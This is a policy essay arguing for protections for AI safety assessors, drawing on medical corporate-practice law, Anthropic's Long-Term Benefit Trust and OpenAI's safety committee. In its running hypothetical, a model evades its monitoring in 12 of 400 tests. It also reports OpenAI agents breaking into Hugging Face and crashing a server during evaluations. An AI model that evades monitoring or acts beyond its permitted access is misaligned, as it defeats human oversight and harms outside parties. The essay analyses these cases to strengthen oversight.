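A law could require engineers to hold most of the votes in an AI company, as doctors must in a medical corporation, but it would not remove the profit motive. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters and that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October 2026, each holding would be worth roughly $21 billion. The founders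 have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the rest is still a large stake. An engineer with a stake that large in Ms Park's company would have as much to gain from Monday's release as any investor.

Anthropic's arrangement weakens the argument that investors should have control because they won't provide money without it. Amazon and Google hold shares that mostly carry no vote, and members of the public bought shares that can never outvote the founders. But few companies could get such terms, and even at Anthropic, the need to pay for $417 billion in leases puts pressure on managers regardless of who has the votes.

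A different ownership rule could require AI companies to buy safety assessments from separate firms owned by engineers. The manager then couldn't reassign Ms Park, because she would work for someone else. But if the AI company could switch firms whenever it disliked a finding, it would have the same power over her firm that the management company had over Dr Lee's practice.

#### The non-interference rule

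Oregon's test of de facto control lists the decisions that a medical practice must make for itself. A similar list for AI might give the assessor the final say over test methods, the time needed for testing, the interpretation of results and the wording of the finding. Managers would still decide which models to build, what to charge for them and which customers to serve.

This rule should also stop the manager from raising the limit so that a failed model passes. Otherwise, Ms Park's finding of 3% would stay in the file but have no effect. The company could still choose a generous limit for future models before testing starts. Senate Bill 53 leaves the same gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a company can adopt its own safety plan, "changing it as needed". A non-interference rule would protect Ms Park when she applies the company's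 standard, but someone else would have to make sure that the standard was adequate.

The chief executive could also accept her finding and release the model regardless, unless the law made a favourable finding a condition of release.

#### The anti-retaliation rule

Ms Park would have to connect her new assignment to a protected report, and the manager could say that another project needed her skills. Sayidali and colleagues give an example of how hard such disputes are to settle. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the discrimination.

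If Ms Park won, she might get her job back or damages. By then the model would have been on sale for months, under the new limit or with Mr Cole's signature.

### The compliant signatory

Mr Cole plays the same role as the friendly physician. His signature makes the decision look like a qualified person's independent judgment, but the manager chose him for the answer he would give. This is a problem even if he is honest and unafraid.

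Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of 20 qualified engineers has a 5% chance of approving it by mistake. If the company has to accept the answer of one engineer, chosen in advance, the chance of releasing the model is 5%. If a manager can keep asking engineers until one says yes, the chance rises to 64%. The 64% figure assumes the engineers make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who share the same data and training would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but asking more people would still make release more likely.

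Requiring outside approval of assessors, as the American aviation regulator does at Boeing, would keep out plainly unqualified people. It wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because Ms Park and Mr Cole might both be approved. An outside body would also have to assign one of them before testing began, and the manager could not be allowed to replace that person after seeing the results. Mr Cole could still put his disagreement in writing, and the outside body could decide who was right about the nine disputed tests.

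Assessors need similar protection from removal. Elliott and colleagues describe an Oregon rule under which only a majority of a practice's licensed shareholders or directors can remove a physician from its board or from office. The rule makes exceptions for specific grounds, including fraud, action against the physician's licence and the end of the physician's employment. The last exception would be a serious flaw in a rule for AI, because a company could remove an assessor by dismissing her. A better rule would require the outside body's consent for both removal and dismissal.

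With both protections, the manager probably couldn't find someone else to sign by Monday. But he could still influence the next assessment through pay and performance reviews, as allegedly happened at Boeing. The outside body would also need enough experts of its own to resist the company's preferences, but many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

#### OpenAI's safety committee

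Another solution is to give someone outside management a veto that no engineer's signature can override. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. At a company with such a committee, Ms Park's manager would gain much less by raising the limit or finding Mr Cole.

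The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found no public details of when or why the committee acted.

The members serve part-time, and the campaign found no evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the commercial board. OpenAI has since taken a step to reduce the overlap. According to Stokel-Walker, the AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer.

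A committee can only act on what it knows, so someone in Ms Park's position would need a right to send her finding directly to the committee, whether it concerned a test or a release. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents then crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI's committee. The advice and the decision to resume were safety judgments about testing, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied to them.

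### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The medical ownership rule gives control to people with a professional duty, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some control to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees now choose four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

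The Trust holds a single share with no right to dividends and no expiry date. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. A director who blocks a profitable release therefore does not need to fear that investors will vote to replace them.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it looks, because the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats without anyone else's consent. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a special procedure for one of the Trust's four directors. If the Trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes that director without cause, a committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.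 An employee vote may be a reasonable check on five unelected trustees, but it is odd for a senior executive to help decide when to hold one.

An empty seat can have a similar effect. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the Trust's four seats had been vacant since May in early October 2026, before the share sale. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

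Some of the Trust's powers are also hard to check. loops notes that the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block major decisions but that its governing provisions had not been disclosed. An outsider can't judge whether this power would be useful without knowing which decisions it covers.

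If Ms Park worked at Anthropic, the Trust could do little to help her by Monday, because it chooses directors and does not approve individual models. Stokel-Walker reports that the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a risky release. The board has a safety and risk committee, and both of its members appear to hold seats that the Trust fills. They might listen to her if she could reach them. The Trust could replace a director, but that takes time, and the new director would still have to persuade a majority of the board to overrule management.

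A change Anthropic made in April 2026 is closer to what she needs. The Trust can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. That makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a lenient reviewer. The company also prohibits retaliation against people who report that it has broken its own framework. Anthropic can change these rules, though, because they are its own.

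*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the 2026 changes, warned against assuming that an AI company's governing documents show who really holds power. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. After a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, led to the dismissal. Even so, the episode shows that employees and investors can force directors to reverse a decision they had the legal right to make. Anthropic's trustees might face the same pressure if they stopped an important release.

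Removing the profit motive at the top also doesn't remove pressure lower down, as the allegations of interference at PeaceHealth, a nonprofit, suggest. A manager who has promised a Monday release may pressure Ms Park even if the trustees would strongly disapprove.

### Objections to a non-interference rule

#### Wrong and strategic refusals

Ms Park may be mistaken about the nine disputed tests. The majority in *Pierce* feared chaos if any researcher could stop a project on grounds of conscience. If each of 20 engineers could block a release alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, together they would block about 64% of safe models. This is a strong argument against giving every engineer a veto, but a much weaker one against giving a veto to a single assigned assessor whose finding the company can appeal.

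An engineer could also use a safety finding to block a project she opposes for other reasons. For instance, someone who opposes a military contract might find it easier to call the model unsafe than to persuade executives to cancel the deal. No source documents such a case at an AI company. To discourage this, the law could require written reasons based on test results and give an outside panel perhaps ten working days to decide an appeal. An engineer should lose her job for inventing results, but not for making a finding that turns out to be wrong.

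#### Management's right to set policy

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their safety rules. Anthropic at first tested its models every three months, then extended the interval to six because it thought hurried tests were worse. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. A law that froze every threshold would have prevented both changes.

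Leaving a framework unchanged can be worse than revising it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had not updated its main framework since April 2025. The company then classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before the framework specified any safeguards for such a model.

Engineers also have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. Ms Park has the expertise to measure whether the model evades its monitoring in more than 1% of tests. But the choice of 1% as the limit depends partly on values, and there is a good case for leaving it to a legislature or regulator. The rule should therefore protect her measurement more strongly than her opinion of the limit. It can let managers change the limit, as long as the change doesn't apply to a model that has already failed.

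#### Confidentiality

An outside reviewer may see unreleased models, security flaws and customers' data. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers, and any company would need such rules. The confidentiality objection is strongest against proposals for broad disclosure, such as Sharma's proposal that engineers be able to discuss risks with professionals at other companies, who may be direct competitors.

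A narrower rule could name the people an engineer may always speak to, such as a board committee and approved reviewers with a duty of secrecy. That would also protect engineers, who would no longer have to guess whether they could be fired for talking to an evaluator.

#### Decisions with no single author

If 30 people contributed to an evaluation, a manager can change its conclusion without overruling any one of them, for example by merging two teams' results, dropping a test as unreliable or rewriting the summary. This objection is hard to dismiss because, as Choi points out, engineers build on other people's choices. The law could require one named person to be responsible for each finding and let any contributor attach a dissent. Ms Park would then be responsible only for the monitoring tests, so it would be harder to blame her for the whole model.

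The same objection will become harder to answer as AI systems take over more of the testing. Suppose an AI system had run the 400 tests and classified the 12 evasions. The manager could change its instructions so that it counted nine of them as harmless, without overruling or firing any employee. A rule that protected only people's judgment would not apply. To cover this case, the rule would also have to give the named assessor control over the AI system's instructions and require the company to record every change to them.
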